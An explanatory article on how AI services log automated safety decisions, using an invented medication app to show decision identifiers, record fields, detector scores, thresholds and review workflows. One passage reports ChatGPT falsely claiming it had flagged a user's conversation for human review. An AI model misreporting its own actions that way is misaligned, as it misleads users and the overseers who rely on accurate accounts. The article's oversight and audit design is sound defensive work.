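# Logging automated safety decisions and deciding when a human should review them

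## What a safety decision is and why it needs an identifier

Companies that run AI chatbots and agents use software to check what a person sends, what the model writes back and, where the model can operate other programs, what it proposes to do. OpenAI (2025), the company behind ChatGPT, describes combining human review with classifiers that assess text, images and audio in real time. After a check, the service does one of four things with the content. It delivers the content with no follow-up (allowed), shows the user a notice (warned), marks the content for follow-up whether or not it is delivered (flagged), or withholds it (blocked).

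A safety decision is one automated judgement on one input, output or proposed action. A decision identifier is a unique value that the service assigns to that judgement and copies into every log, alert and review case that concerns it. The decision record is the structured entry under that identifier. Problems arise when people mistake something related, such as a detector's score or a chatbot's own account of what it has done, for the decision itself.

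### One message, two decisions

A hypothetical health-information assistant in a patient app makes 1,000,000 safety decisions a day, a tenth of them on a screen that answers medication questions. That screen is a surface, a particular place where people use the system. The app's general chat screen is another.

A patient types on the medication screen that she can't remember whether she took her sleeping tablet, and asks if another one would be dangerous. Before the message reaches the model, the app sends it to a detector, a program that estimates whether content falls into a harm category. The detector scores each category from 0 to 1, and the score for self-harm intent is 0.34.

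The score alone doesn't determine the outcome. The app's team has written a policy, a set of rules with thresholds, and set the self-harm threshold for this screen at 0.30. At or above that score, the app shows a notice with a pharmacist's number and a crisis line, and passes the message on to the model. The outcome is "warned". The team set the threshold for the general chat screen at 0.60, so the same message with the same score would have been "allowed" there.

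The model's reply advises against a second tablet, describes the signs of having taken too much and suggests calling the pharmacist. Two detectors check the reply before the patient sees it. One returns a self-harm score of 0.57, above the 0.50 threshold for replies, presumably because the text mentions overdose. The other checks for dosing recommendations and is negative. The policy's rule for this combination is to deliver the reply and mark it for follow-up, so the outcome is "flagged". The patient sees a notice and the answer, but is not told that the reply was marked.

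One exchange has now produced two safety decisions, based on three detector results. The figures in this example are invented, but the parts are standard. OpenAI's *Moderation*, a developer guide to the company's free detector, describes a result with an overall yes-or-no field called "flagged", plus a yes or no and a score between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen categories. In its worked example, the detector flags a frame from a war film for violence, with a score of 0.86, but not for graphic violence, with a score of 0.38.

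The guide also shows where the sequence above can break. If an app streams a reply to the screen as the model writes it, the scores arrive only after the full reply exists, so "blocked" may mean removing text that the patient has already read. A moderation step can also fail and return an error instead of scores. The policy needs a rule for that case too, and the resulting safety decision is made without evidence. A score of 0 can also mislead, because when an image is sent without text, the detector returns 0 for every text-only category without checking the image for it.

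### A flag is evidence for a decision

A classifier flag is a detector's yes-or-no signal that content may fall in a harm category. OpenAI tells developers to treat moderation scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic blocking decisions, because, according to its guide, a refusal can itself trigger a flag by discussing the harmful thing it refuses. Something similar happened to the reply in the invented app. If the team had blocked every flagged reply, the person who needed the warning about a second tablet would not have received it. Counting every flag as a violation would also have recorded some of the assistant's most careful answers as violations.

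The same guide suggests starting with the "flagged" field for a first-pass decision, and a small service could reasonably rely on that field alone. But blocking whatever the detector flags is still a policy that somebody chose, and the record should show that choice.

People who build detectors make a similar point about their own products. *RealGuard* (2026), a paper on a safeguard model that also writes short explanations for human reviewers, warns in its ethics statement that such systems may miss harmful content, restrict harmless content, or produce misleading explanations. It calls for human-defined policies and review workflows to guide the decisions. The warning does not indicate how often these errors occur.

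The difference between flagging a message and deciding what to do about it is now at issue in court. The family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, is suing OpenAI. Their *First Amended Complaint* alleges that the company's moderation system flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that the rate rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than twenty by April. It also alleges that OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation and that the last image he uploaded scored 0% for self-harm. OpenAI denies responsibility and told the court that the full chat history shows ChatGPT did not cause his death and directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

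These are positions in litigation, not findings. The family counts detector results, while the company counts replies from the model. Neither count shows what rule applied when a message scored above 90%, or whether any rule used the score at all. A score alone also doesn't show when it was computed. The family presents the scores as what OpenAI's systems recorded at the time, but any developer can run the company's moderation endpoint on old messages. A decision record for each message, with the time of the decision and the policy version (the exact rules and thresholds then in force), would answer both questions.

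Human review can also come between the flag and the decision. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that a ChatGPT user described gun-violence scenarios over several days in June 2025. OpenAI sends conversations to human reviewers when users express intent to harm others. About a dozen employees discussed alerting the Canadian police about this user, but management decided against it. Months later, she became the prime suspect in a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. A log containing only the detector's flag would have omitted management's decision, which is the part people most want to examine.

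Some tools already record decisions and findings separately. For example, a Microsoft tracing library has one function for recording the decision of a guardrail (its word for an automated check), with an optional reason, and another for recording a security finding.

### A complaint with three partial logs

The next morning, the patient in the invented app complains that the crisis line was insulting. She wants to know why she got it and whether a stranger will read her conversation. Three systems hold relevant information.

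| System in the invented app | What its log holds | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| App server | Account, screen, time the notice appeared | Scores, the rule that applied |
| Detector service | Scores, time of the call, its own result number | Account, screen, outcome |
| Model gateway | Prompt, reply, model version | Scores, whether a notice appeared |

She remembers that it was about nine o'clock. If decisions are spread evenly over time, the app makes nearly 7,000 safety decisions in ten minutes, about 700 of them on the medication screen. The server log narrows the search because it records her account and the second the notice appeared. But the detector's log records neither account nor screen, and its clock may not match the server's. Even a five-second window contains about 58 decisions. An investigator could try to match entries by content and would probably get it right, but a probable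 match is a weak basis for answering a patient, and a weaker one in court. Nothing in the logs proves that any three entries concern the same event.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a similar, hypothetical case. A bank's chatbot recommends a mortgage that the underwriters later judge unsuitable, and the bank's risk team needs to know which model version, prompt template and rollout settings were live at the time. That information is scattered across experiment trackers, build logs, configuration files and email threads. The paper claims that many current deployments look like this but offers no survey to support the claim. Still, every part of the scenario is ordinary, and each team kept logs that suited its own work.

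A decision identifier is easy to add if it is done early. The app creates the identifier before the first detector runs, so that even a check that crashes leaves a record. The app sends the identifier with every call, and each system stores it with its other log data. Support staff can then search for one value instead of guessing from timestamps which records belong together.

The invented app needs its own identifier for each safety decision, with the detectors' result numbers recorded under it. A detector's result number, such as the one in OpenAI's moderation results, identifies a single detector call, but the app's decision on the reply drew on two detectors and a rule that neither of them contained. The record also needs separate identifiers for the request and the account. Microsoft's library has a comparable arrangement. Developers should attach each guardrail check to the operation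 it protects, such as a call to the model, and may attach several checks to one operation, so an investigator who finds the operation can also find its checks.

### A debugging log and an audit record

An identifier lets people find log entries but doesn't make the entries trustworthy. Developers wrote the logs in the table with crashes in mind rather than complaints. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) distinguishes logging from audit. A developer writes a debugging log to find faults. It is often free text, and it exists only where somebody thought to add a line of code. An audit record is evidence for a person who must establish what the system did and under whose authority, perhaps long afterwards and with only some of the files. Tallam gives audit records four properties.

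Every safety decision record follows one schema fixed in advance. An investigator can then search for all the warned outcomes on the medication screen last Tuesday, which they couldn't do with lines like "moderation hit, showing banner".

It is also complete by construction. The component that makes the decision produces one record each time, and the components that carry the decision out add whether they did so. Completeness therefore no longer depends on each developer's diligence. In the invented app, the record of the warned message would contain the policy's instruction to show the notice and the server's confirmation that it appeared.

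Tamper-evident means that a later change to the record can be detected, though not necessarily prevented. Tallam therefore has staff correct a mistake by adding a new record that refers to the original, which stays unchanged. *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) prescribes the same for its audit log, where each correction cites the identifier of the event it corrects, so every event needs an identifier.

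The remaining property, which Tallam considers the hardest, is that an investigator can reconstruct events from partial information. From any subset of the records, the investigator should be able to work out a range of possible events that always includes what did happen and narrows as more records turn up. This requires a way to tell a missing record from an event that never occurred. Suppose the invented app loses a day of detector logs. The server's entry for the delivered reply still carries the identifier of the decision on that reply, so an investigator can tell that the decision took place, that it ended in delivery, and that the scores are lost. Without the identifier, the investigator couldn't tell the lost record from a check that never ran.

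This scheme comes from a single-author preprint. Tallam tested reconstruction on 1,000 synthetic workflows and it succeeded in all of them, but the test simulated the agent and the systems around it. The architecture governs what agents do and explicitly excludes what models say, so it was not designed for text checks on a chat screen. Its four properties still seem to apply to them, since none requires the thing being judged to be an action. Ojewale and colleagues, writing about the whole life of a model rather than single decisions, also ask for records that are structured, tamper-evident and usable by someone who has only part of the trail.

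Debugging logs are still useful alongside records of safety decisions. An engineer investigating a slow detector wants timings and error traces, which don't need cryptographic seals.

### Who reads the records

Incident reviewers, who establish after the fact what happened and why, start from one event and then look at related records. Appeal handlers decide whether to reverse an outcome that a user contests, so they need the content as the system received it and the rule that applied. Engineers mostly read records in bulk. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its detector and warns that policies that rely on the detector's scores may need recalibration. If warned outcomes in the invented app doubled overnight, the team would have to find out whether the patients or the scores had changed.

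Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires systems it classes as high-risk to log events automatically. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the Act's duties into questions for companies that use language models in hiring. One is whether the logs are detailed enough to reconstruct whether a given decision fell within the system's intended use. Another is what the company stores about each flagged risk event for later root-cause analysis. The suggested record is the input, the model version, the pipeline steps, the time, and the user or service that invoked the decision. These questions are guidance, not law, but a company that cannot answer such questions about a particular event will struggle to show regulators that it complies.

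The people affected by these decisions usually have no record of them. Fortune (2025) reported that ChatGPT repeatedly generated false claims that it had flagged its conversation with a user named Brooks to OpenAI. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, found these claims when he studied the full chats. According to Futurism, when Brooks asked for proof, the chatbot replied that the conversation had triggered a critical internal moderation flag, although ChatGPT can neither start a human review nor read the system that flags conversations. No record supported the reply, and Brooks had no reference number that he could ask OpenAI to look up.

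A service may have reason to hide some flags from its users, since people who learn what triggers a flag can reword what they write to avoid it. That reason is weak for warned outcomes, where the user has already seen the notice. In the invented app, the notice could include a short reference linked to the decision identifier, and the patient could quote that reference in her complaint.

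## What to record for each decision

When the patient quotes the reference from her notice, support staff can go straight to the right record. Whether they can answer her depends on what the app stored at nine o'clock the previous morning. The team may have changed a threshold since then, or the detector's maker may have released a new model, and nobody can work out from the new versions what the old ones did.

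The record below is for the second decision in the invented exchange, which was about the reply that the app delivered and marked for follow-up. All its values are invented, and the identifiers and hashes are shorter than real ones.

```json
{
  "schema": "decision-record/1.0",
  "decision_id": "dec_8f31",
  "parent_decision_id": "dec_8f2c",
  "request_id": "req_5521",
  "provider_request_id": "preq_e810",
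  "response_id": "resp_a90e",
  "conversation_id": "conv_77b4",
  "safety_id": "u_3e9c71",
  "time": "2026-10-05T09:02:14.318Z",
  "writer": "safety-server-3",
  "sequence": 4182207,
  "surface": "medication_screen",
  "checked": {
    "kind": "model_reply",
    "content_hash": "9c1e04",
    "model_version": "assistant-2026-09-15",
    "prompt_template": "medication-answers/31"
  },
  "detectors": [
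    {
      "name": "harm-categories",
      "version": "4.2.0",
      "result_id": "hc_60d2",
      "status": "ok",
      "error": null,
      "scores": {
        "self_harm": {"score": 0.57, "threshold": 0.50},
        "self_harm_intent": {"score": 0.12, "threshold": 0.50},
        "self_harm_instructions": {"score": 0.21, "threshold": 0.40},
        "violence": {"score": 0.02, "threshold": 0.70},
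        "illicit": {"score": 0.03, "threshold": 0.60}
      }
    },
    {
      "name": "dosing-advice",
      "version": "1.9.3",
      "result_id": "da_1b7f",
      "status": "ok",
      "error": null,
      "scores": {
        "dosing_recommendation": {"score": 0.08, "threshold": 0.40}
      }
    }
  ],
  "policy": {
    "id": "medication-screen",
    "version": "2026-09-22.1",
    "rule": "reply-07"
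  },
  "outcome": "flagged",
  "reason_code": "SELF_HARM_TOPIC_NO_DOSING",
  "delivery": {
    "status": "delivered_in_full",
    "confirmed_by": "app-server-1",
    "time": "2026-10-05T09:02:14.902Z",
    "content_hash": "9c1e04"
  },
  "human_actions": [
    {
      "time": "2026-10-06T10:40:07Z",
      "actor": "support_04",
      "action": "opened_case",
      "case_id": "case_1186"
    }
  ]
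}
```

When the app makes a decision, it records every field up to and including the reason code. The delivery details and human actions come later, from other systems. The app stores each as a separate entry under the same decision identifier, so the original entry stays unchanged. The investigator's screen shows the entries together, as shown here.

| Field | Investigator's question |
|---|---|
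| `decision_id` | Which log entries, alerts and cases concern this judgement? |
| `parent_decision_id` | Which earlier decision led to this one? |
| `request_id`, `provider_request_id`, `response_id` | Which exchange was it, and which of the model's replies? |
| `conversation_id` | What came before and after? |
| `safety_id` | Has the same account had similar outcomes? |
| `time`, `writer`, `sequence` | When did it happen, in what order, and is a neighbouring record missing? |
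| `surface` | Where was the patient in the app? |
| `checked` | Did the app judge a message, a reply or a proposed action, and which text exactly? |
| `detectors` | Which programs examined it, what did they find, and did any fail? |
| `policy` | Which rules were in force, and which one settled the matter? |
| `outcome`, `reason_code` | What did the app decide, and why? |
| `delivery` | What reached the screen? |
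| `human_actions` | Who looked at it or changed it afterwards? |

Timestamps alone don't establish the order of events, because clocks on different machines drift apart and events can overlap. NVIDIA's *Span Reference*, the tracing documentation for its guardrails library, covers a mode in which a message is checked while the model generates its reply, and the trace has a field for which finished first. In the invented app, each safety server numbers its own records, so if number 4182206 is missing, the investigator knows that a record is gone.

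### What exactly the app checked

Someone reading a record can easily mistake a check on part of an item for a check on all of it. When a model calls a tool (another program, such as a pharmacy's ordering system), OpenAI's moderation can cover the arguments the model sends and the output it gets back, but never the tool's name or description. If the record contained only "tool call: passed", a reader might assume that a detector had checked the name and description too.

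The content hash is a short code computed from the text, and it changes if the text changes. An investigator can use it to check whether the reply the patient copied into her complaint is the one the detectors scored, even if the app did not keep the text. Microsoft's tracing library has an optional field for a hash of the input. Plain hashes protect short messages poorly, since anyone with access to the log can compute the hash of "I want to die" and search for it. The invented app therefore mixes a secret key into each hash.

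Each record includes the model version and the prompt template because a harmful answer may have nothing to do with the detectors. Ojewale and colleagues also describe a hypothetical health system in which an assistant drafts visit notes and the safety team later finds delays in following up on abnormal test results. They recommend versioning both prompts and safety policies, and recording who made each change and when.

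### How the identifiers join

The patient's reference leads to `dec_8f2c`, the decision on her message. That record contains the self-harm intent score of 0.34, the threshold of 0.30 and the rule for showing a crisis line, so staff can explain the notice. It doesn't show whether a stranger will read her conversation, because the app marked the reply for follow-up, not the message. To find that out, staff search for the request identifier that both records share and find `dec_8f31`, the decision on the reply, with the outcome "flagged".

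From there they can reach the other logs, using the detectors' result numbers to look up records in the detector service and the response identifier to find the prompt and reply at the model gateway. They can also use the conversation identifier to find earlier exchanges, which would matter a great deal if she had written last week that she was saving up tablets.

The parent identifier shows why a decision came about. Suppose the app had blocked the model's first reply and asked for another. Both replies would belong to the same request, and the timestamps would show their order, but only the parent identifier would show that the block led to the second reply.

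The record also needs the identifiers that the model's provider assigned. According to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, developers who receive a safety alert should use its request and response identifiers to find the affected work in their own records, which they can do only if they stored those identifiers. Some fields will be empty at first. For example, the record of the patient's message has no response identifier because the app checked the message before the model replied.

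### A safety identifier stands for an account

A safety identifier, which OpenAI's interfaces call `safety_identifier`, is a stable pseudonymous value that stands for an end user across requests. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends but does not require it for products where individual users interact with a model. The developer hashes a username or email address, so that OpenAI receives a code instead of a name. For visitors who haven't logged in, the developer can send a session identifier. OpenAI can then trace abuse to one end user and, it says, block that user without cutting off the developer's whole organisation.

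The value does not carry over between interfaces or sessions. A developer who already sends it with text requests also has to send the same value with every image request and, in a header, whenever the app creates or connects a realtime session. If the invented app added a voice feature and its developers forgot the header, OpenAI would not know that the voice calls came from an account it had already seen.

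A gateway can also shorten a safety identifier before it reaches the model provider. Vercel's gateway, which forwards requests to several providers, accepts at most 64 characters and, on one of its interfaces, truncates longer values, according to Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers*. OpenAI's image interface accepts up to 128. A SHA-256 hash is exactly 64 characters in its usual written form. If a developer adds the prefix "u_", truncation at the gateway removes the last two characters, and a search for the full value in the provider's records finds nothing. The app should shorten the identifier itself and store exactly what it sends.

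An internal account number is better to hash than an email address because it is less likely to change. If a patient changes her email address, she gets a new hash, and her earlier records are no longer linked to her later ones. Anyone who has a list of email addresses can also hash them all and look for matches, so hashing with a secret key is as useful here as it is for short messages.

Each decision needs its own identifier in addition to the safety identifier. A patient who exchanges twelve messages with the assistant in a morning produces at least 24 decisions, all under one safety identifier. Staff with only that identifier would have to guess from timestamps which decision was meant. The safety identifier doesn't reliably identify one person either. A husband who asks about his wife's tablets on her account appears under her identifier, and a visitor who isn't logged in may get a new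 one with each session. Printing the safety identifier on notices and support tickets would also weaken privacy, because anyone who saw a ticket could use it to link all of that patient's health questions.

The safety identifier is useful for finding patterns, such as an account that received six warnings in a week. OpenAI's reference pages describe a similar division in its safety objects, where a safety case has an identifier for an entity and an alert has identifiers for a request and a response.

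### Scores need thresholds and versions

Custom policies may need recalibration, as OpenAI warns, because a detector update can change scores while the threshold stays the same. Suppose the maker of the invented app's harm detector releases version 4.3.0, and the same reply now scores 0.46 instead of 0.57. With the threshold still at 0.50, the outcome changes from "flagged" to "allowed", even though nobody has changed the policy. If every record includes the detector's version, the team can see whether flagged outcomes fell when the new release arrived.

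Some detectors make it difficult to record the exact version. Developers call OpenAI's moderation model by the name `omni-moderation-latest`, and the sample result in OpenAI's guide has the same name in its model field. The name refers to whichever model OpenAI is running at the time, so two records with the same detector name may come from different models. A team can work around this by scoring the same few hundred test messages every day and keeping the results. If the scores change from one day to the next, the detector probably changed between those two runs, and the team can use the time in each decision record in place of the missing version.

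Copying the thresholds into each record is useful even though the policy version already includes them, and it adds only a few bytes. An investigator who has only this record can confirm that 0.57 was above the limit. The copy also reveals when a server was still using last week's thresholds under this week's policy label.

The record should include every category's score, even those far below their thresholds. With only yes-or-no flags, the team couldn't later count how many more replies a lower threshold would have caught. Lowering the threshold for self-harm instructions from 0.40 to 0.20, for instance, would have caught the reply in the example, which scored 0.21.

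The log should also record what the detector checked for each score, because a score near zero may only mean that the detector did not check the input. OpenAI's moderation results list, for each category, which types of input the score applies to. In the guide's war-film example, the harassment score is about 0.001, and only the empty list for that category shows that the detector did not check the image for harassment.

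### A failed check is an error

If the harm detector had timed out on the reply, its entry in the record would be:

```json
{
  "name": "harm-categories",
  "version": "4.2.0",
  "result_id": null,
  "status": "error",
  "error": "timeout_after_800_ms",
  "scores": null
}
```

The scores are null because the failed check did not measure them. If a developer's code replaced the nulls with zeros, the reply would appear to have the lowest possible risk. NVIDIA's library likewise omits the count of tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) when the model's provider did not return one, so that nobody mistakes a missing value for a real zero.

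The app must still deliver or withhold a reply that went unchecked. It should not record the outcome as "allowed", because a detector outage would then look like an hour with unusually few blocked or flagged replies. The invented app's policy is to withhold the reply on the medication screen and record the outcome as "blocked". On the general chat screen, the app delivers the reply, marks it for follow-up and records the outcome as "flagged". Both records have the reason code `CHECK_FAILED`.

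Developers can make this mistake without noticing. In Microsoft's Python example, the code opens a trace with the decision already set to "allow", runs the check, and then changes the decision to "deny". If the check crashed, the trace might keep the "allow". Microsoft's documentation for the JavaScript version of the library describes functions for recording an error or a cancellation. The invented app avoids the problem by writing a short entry with the status "started" before each check. If no result follows, the investigator knows that the check did not finish.

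### Outcome, delivery and later changes

A decision's outcome is the action the policy called for, which may differ from what appears on the user's screen. Logius' *Authorization Decision Log*, a standard from the Dutch government's digital services organisation, covers systems in which one component makes a decision and another enforces it. The enforcing component can fail. OpenAI's safety alerts include a `request_paused` field that shows whether OpenAI registered a block on a request, but OpenAI cautions that this does not confirm that the response stopped running.

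In the invented record, the app server adds the delivery entry, with its own hash of the text it displayed. The two hashes match, so the patient saw the same text that the detectors had scored. The hashes would differ if the server had trimmed the reply or replaced it with a refusal. NVIDIA's experimental engine, IORails, can store the text that the caller received. For a blocked request, that text is the refusal message, so an investigator has to look elsewhere for what the model originally wrote.

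A reason code comes from a fixed list, so staff can count the codes and match each one to a sentence that a patient would understand. *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, describes a user's appeal against a warning. According to the post, the reply identified neither the prompt that triggered the warning nor the relevant part of the usage policy. This is one user's account, and a company may have good reason to withhold such details. But support staff can only choose whether to give an explanation if the record contains one.

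People may act on a decision long after the software has finished with it. The log entry for each human action needs to include who acted, when, and what they did, plus the old and new values if they changed the outcome. Microsoft's function for updating a decision partway through a check suits live tracing, but an investigator also needs to see the decision as it stood before the update. In Ojewale and colleagues' clinical scenario, reviewers want to know how often clinicians accepted the assistant's suggestions with minimal edits, which the model's output alone would not show.

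### Formats that already exist

A team can borrow much of this record from existing software. Open Policy Agent is an open-source program that evaluates rules for other programs, for example whether an employee may open a colleague's salary page. Its *Decision Logs*, which includes an example from version 1.19.0, describes an event for each decision, with a unique `decision_id`. The program also returns this identifier to the application that requested the decision, which can store it with its own records. Other identifiers link the event to traces from other systems. The event includes the revision of each bundle, or package of rules, that produced the decision. It also lists the rules that evaluated successfully, if the people who wrote them gave them identifiers.

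Some rules depend on results that change from one moment to the next, such as the answer from a web service. Open Policy Agent can also log those results so that an engineer can replay the decision later with the same inputs, although it drops them if they make the event too large to upload. A detector's score is the same kind of result, so if the invented app's team records the scores, it can rerun its policy without calling a detector that may have changed since. When Open Policy Agent removes sensitive data, it lists the erased fields, so an investigator can tell a deleted password from one that was never there.

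OpenTelemetry is an open standard for tracing a request as it passes through different programs. In December 2025, contributors proposed adding attributes for guardrails, with five decision types: allow, deny, modify, warn and audit. The proposal was still an unmerged draft in May 2026. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* page now directs readers to a separate repository for generative AI. TrueFoundry's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Semantic Conventions*, a vendor's overview from August 2026, reports that the conventions in that repository are marked "Development" and had no official release by 21 August. A team that wants to use the proposed names should first check whether the maintainers have accepted them, and expect to rename fields later.

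The proposed types allow, deny and warn correspond to the outcomes "allowed", "blocked" and "warned" in this record. Audit is closest to "flagged", at least when the app delivers the content. Modify has no matching outcome, but the invented app's record would show that a reply was modified because its two hashes would differ.

Microsoft's library has fifteen fields for a guardrail's decision, including the policy version, the guardrail's version, a reason code and whether the check altered the content. Only the type of content and the decision are mandatory, so a valid entry can contain only "model input, allow". A separate structure, described in Microsoft's *Interface GuardrailFinding*, holds each detector finding with a category, a severity and an optional score, but has no field for a threshold.

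| What the investigator needs | Open Policy Agent | Microsoft | NVIDIA (IORails) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy version | Bundle revision | Optional | No field |
| Detector version | No dedicated field | Optional | Model name, if the check calls a language model |
| Scores | Only if the app includes them in the input | Optional | No field |
| Thresholds | Only if the app includes them in the input | No field | No field |
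| Outcome | Any value the policy returns | Required | A field that appears only when the check blocks |
| Reason | Identifiers of the rules, if they have them | Optional code and text | Text, for blocks only, with content capture on |
| Text after the check | No dedicated field | Optional | Only with content capture on |

NVIDIA's engine does not capture content by default, because prompts and replies may be sensitive. An operator who keeps that default will have a record that a check blocked something, but not the reason. These formats show what their designers expected investigators to need, which is not evidence that using them improves an investigation.

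### A test of decision records

In *Brain API*, Chernov (2026), an independent researcher, proposes software that takes a goal, compares several ways of reaching it, discards those that break a policy and chooses among the rest. The software stores each choice in a "decision artifact", which lists the options it considered and why it rejected some of them. To test this record format, Chernov compared it with the log of an admission controller, a program that accepts or rejects one proposed change at a time. The policies and sample cases came from a public library for Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many computers.

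Chernov set six questions that an auditor might ask after a decision. An auditor could answer all six from the artifact, but only two from the admission log: whether the system admitted the request, and the reason for any rejection. The log did not show which option the system used, what else it considered, or whether an acceptable alternative existed, and nobody could re-derive the decision from it.

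The six-to-two result is weaker than it looks. Chernov chose the questions and tested his own system on a small set of cases, a limit that the paper acknowledges. The comparison's design also favours the artifact, because an admission controller receives a single proposal and has no alternatives to log. A detector on a chat screen is in much the same position. The prototype scored six out of six even though its records lacked some of what Chernov's own definition of an artifact includes. They omitted the decision's context and gave the policy version only in the text of a violation message. An investigator at the patient app would want the policy version early on, but none of the six questions covers it.

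Re-deriving the decision is the most useful part to borrow. For each of ten decisions, Chernov picked the highest-ranked option that the artifact listed as having passed the policy, and it always matched the system's choice. An investigator can run a similar check on the invented record. The self-harm score of 0.57 is above 0.50, and the dosing score of 0.08 is below 0.40. In that policy version, rule `reply-07` delivers such a reply and marks it for follow-up, so the outcome should be "flagged", and it is. If the record had "allowed", either the software or the record would be wrong. This check can't show whether 0.57 was a sensible score for that reply.

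Chernov also found that the prototype permitted anything no rule prohibited, a hidden assumption that matters for the most common records. When he tried it on policies written in Cedar, a language for access permissions, the policies required the opposite, because Cedar denies anything no rule permits.

Most of the invented app's million daily decisions end in "allowed" because no rule applied. From the outcome alone, an investigator couldn't tell whether no rule applied, a rule deliberately exempted the content, or the app loaded an empty policy by mistake. The app therefore records a separate reason code, `NO_RULE_MATCHED`, when no rule applies. If that code suddenly appears on every decision from the medication screen, the team should look for a missing policy.

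## Handling allowed, warned, flagged and blocked outcomes differently

The invented app warned the patient about her message and flagged the model's reply, but it delivered both. The warning appeared on her screen, while the flag created work for the app's staff. A single outcome label therefore mixes what the user received with what follow-up the service opened.

| Outcome | Delivery | Notice to the user | Follow-up | Appeal | Typical error |
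|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed | In full | None | None, apart from a random sample | None, though a user can report the content | A harmful item that the detectors missed |
| Warned | Usually in full | Always | The warning joins the account's history | Against the warning | A notice the user didn't deserve, or a run of warnings that nobody connects |
| Flagged | In full or withheld, as the policy directs | Usually none | Staff or another program examine it | Rarely possible, because the user doesn't know | A harmless item about a harmful subject |
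| Blocked | Withheld, or cut off partway | A refusal or an error message | Only if the policy also opens a case | Against the block | A harmless item that the user needed |

The four labels don't cover every outcome, and they sometimes overlap. According to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, ChatGPT typically responds to problematic content by warning the user or blocking the model's answer, and may also stop the user from sharing the chat. None of the labels covers a chat that its owner can read but not share. An item that the app withholds and also sends for review is both blocked and flagged. If one team counts it only as blocked and another only as flagged, their totals aren't comparable.

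The invented app keeps the label as a summary and records the answers to the two questions separately. For the reply, the decision record gains these fields:

```json
"outcome": "flagged",
"ordered": {
  "delivery": "full",
  "notice": null,
  "follow_up": "review"
}
```

For the patient's message, the same three fields would contain "full", "crisis_line" and "count_only". Staff can then count everything the app withheld, or everything it sent for review, regardless of label.

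### Repeated warnings

A log that only distinguished delivered from withheld content would record the patient's message as an ordinary delivery. That matters little for one message, but suppose she asks about extra sleeping tablets on six nights in one week, and the self-harm intent score is between 0.30 and 0.40 each time. No single message would alarm a reader, but six might be a reason to phone her. If the app had recorded them as allowed, they would be lost among nearly 7 million allowed decisions from that week. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) notes that some risks become clear only from a pattern within a long conversation or across several.

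Penalties also depend on a user's history. In a transparency report under the EU's Digital Services Act, OpenAI lists the user's track record and the severity of the violation among the factors that determine which action it takes. A service that logs warnings as allowed outcomes can't look up a user's earlier warnings when it chooses a penalty.

The number of warnings on an account can mislead because false warnings aren't independent. A patient with chronic insomnia who asks about her tablets every night will trigger the same rule every night, so six warnings on her account may be the same mistake repeated. If the errors were independent and each message had a 0.5% chance of a false warning, a patient who sent ten messages in a week would have about a 1-in-900 chance of two or more false warnings, and two warnings would look like strong evidence. Anyone who reads the count should also see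 which rule triggered each warning.

Staff also need to know whether she saw the warnings. OpenAI tells account holders that continued violations after a warning may lead to further restrictions or permanent closure. Those penalties are fair only if the warning arrived, which the invented app's staff can check from the server's confirmation.

Some warnings should never be sent. In March 2025, developers in the OpenAI forum thread *False Child exploitation policy violation warning from OpenAI* compared emails accusing their organisations of a high volume of requests related to child exploitation. One had an unreleased app that summarised wine menus and hadn't used its API key for 24 days. Another, who used OpenAI's models to extract data from transfer receipts, appealed and posted the reply, which said that OpenAI had carefully reviewed the account, was upholding the warning and would consider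 no further appeals. Someone writing for OpenAI then apologised in the thread for mistakenly sending the warning to too many organisations, and one user posted an email retracting it.

The posts don't show how many organisations received the warning or what went wrong. But a warning that cited many requests when there were few or none could have been caught with a record of the decisions behind it. If every warning had to list the identifiers of those decisions, the software could refuse to send one with an empty list, and the person handling the appeal could check the decisions listed. The retraction needs its own entry in the account's history, or the mistaken warning will count against the organisation next time.

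### Most flags are false when harm is rare

Recording a warning as an allowed outcome loses information, but blocking everything the detectors flag withholds a lot of legitimate content. The amount withheld depends mostly on how rare harmful content is.

Suppose that 1,000 of the invented app's 1,000,000 daily decisions (0.1%) concern harmful items. The detectors flag 90% of the harmful items (their recall) and wrongly flag 0.5% of the harmless ones (their false-positive rate). The policy allows everything the detectors don't flag.

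| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectors flag it | 900 | 4,995 | 5,895 |
| Detectors don't flag it | 100 | 994,005 | 994,105 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 900 out of 5,895 here, or about 15%. The detectors classify about 99.5% of all items correctly, which is less than the roughly 99.9% that a detector would get right by never flagging anything. Because there are 999 harmless items for every harmful one, even a small error rate on the harmless items produces most of the flags.

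The same detectors can have very different precision on different screens. Suppose half of the harmful items appear on the medication screen, which accounts for a tenth of the decisions. The detectors would flag 450 harmful and about 498 harmless items there, for a precision of about 47%. On the rest of the app, they would flag 450 harmful and about 4,498 harmless items, for a precision of about 9%. A team that knows only the overall precision of 15% would trust the flags too little on the medication screen and too much elsewhere.

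If the policy blocked every flagged item, the app would withhold between five and six harmless items for each harmful one. Many of the harmless items would presumably be careful answers on difficult subjects, like the one about the second tablet. OpenAI's moderation guide lists filtering content, sending a request for review and intervening with an account as separate uses of the results.

An app can choose between these responses by score. Suppose 600 of the 5,895 flagged items score above 0.9, and 450 of those are harmful. If the app blocks only these 600, it stops half of the harmful items that the detectors caught and withholds 150 harmless ones, compared with 4,995 if it blocked every flagged item. The other 5,295 flagged items include 450 harmful ones, about one in twelve. That is too few to justify blocking them all, but it may be enough for a notice or a review. A notice burdens a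 harmless user less than a block does, but it can still upset them, as it did the patient who found the crisis line insulting.

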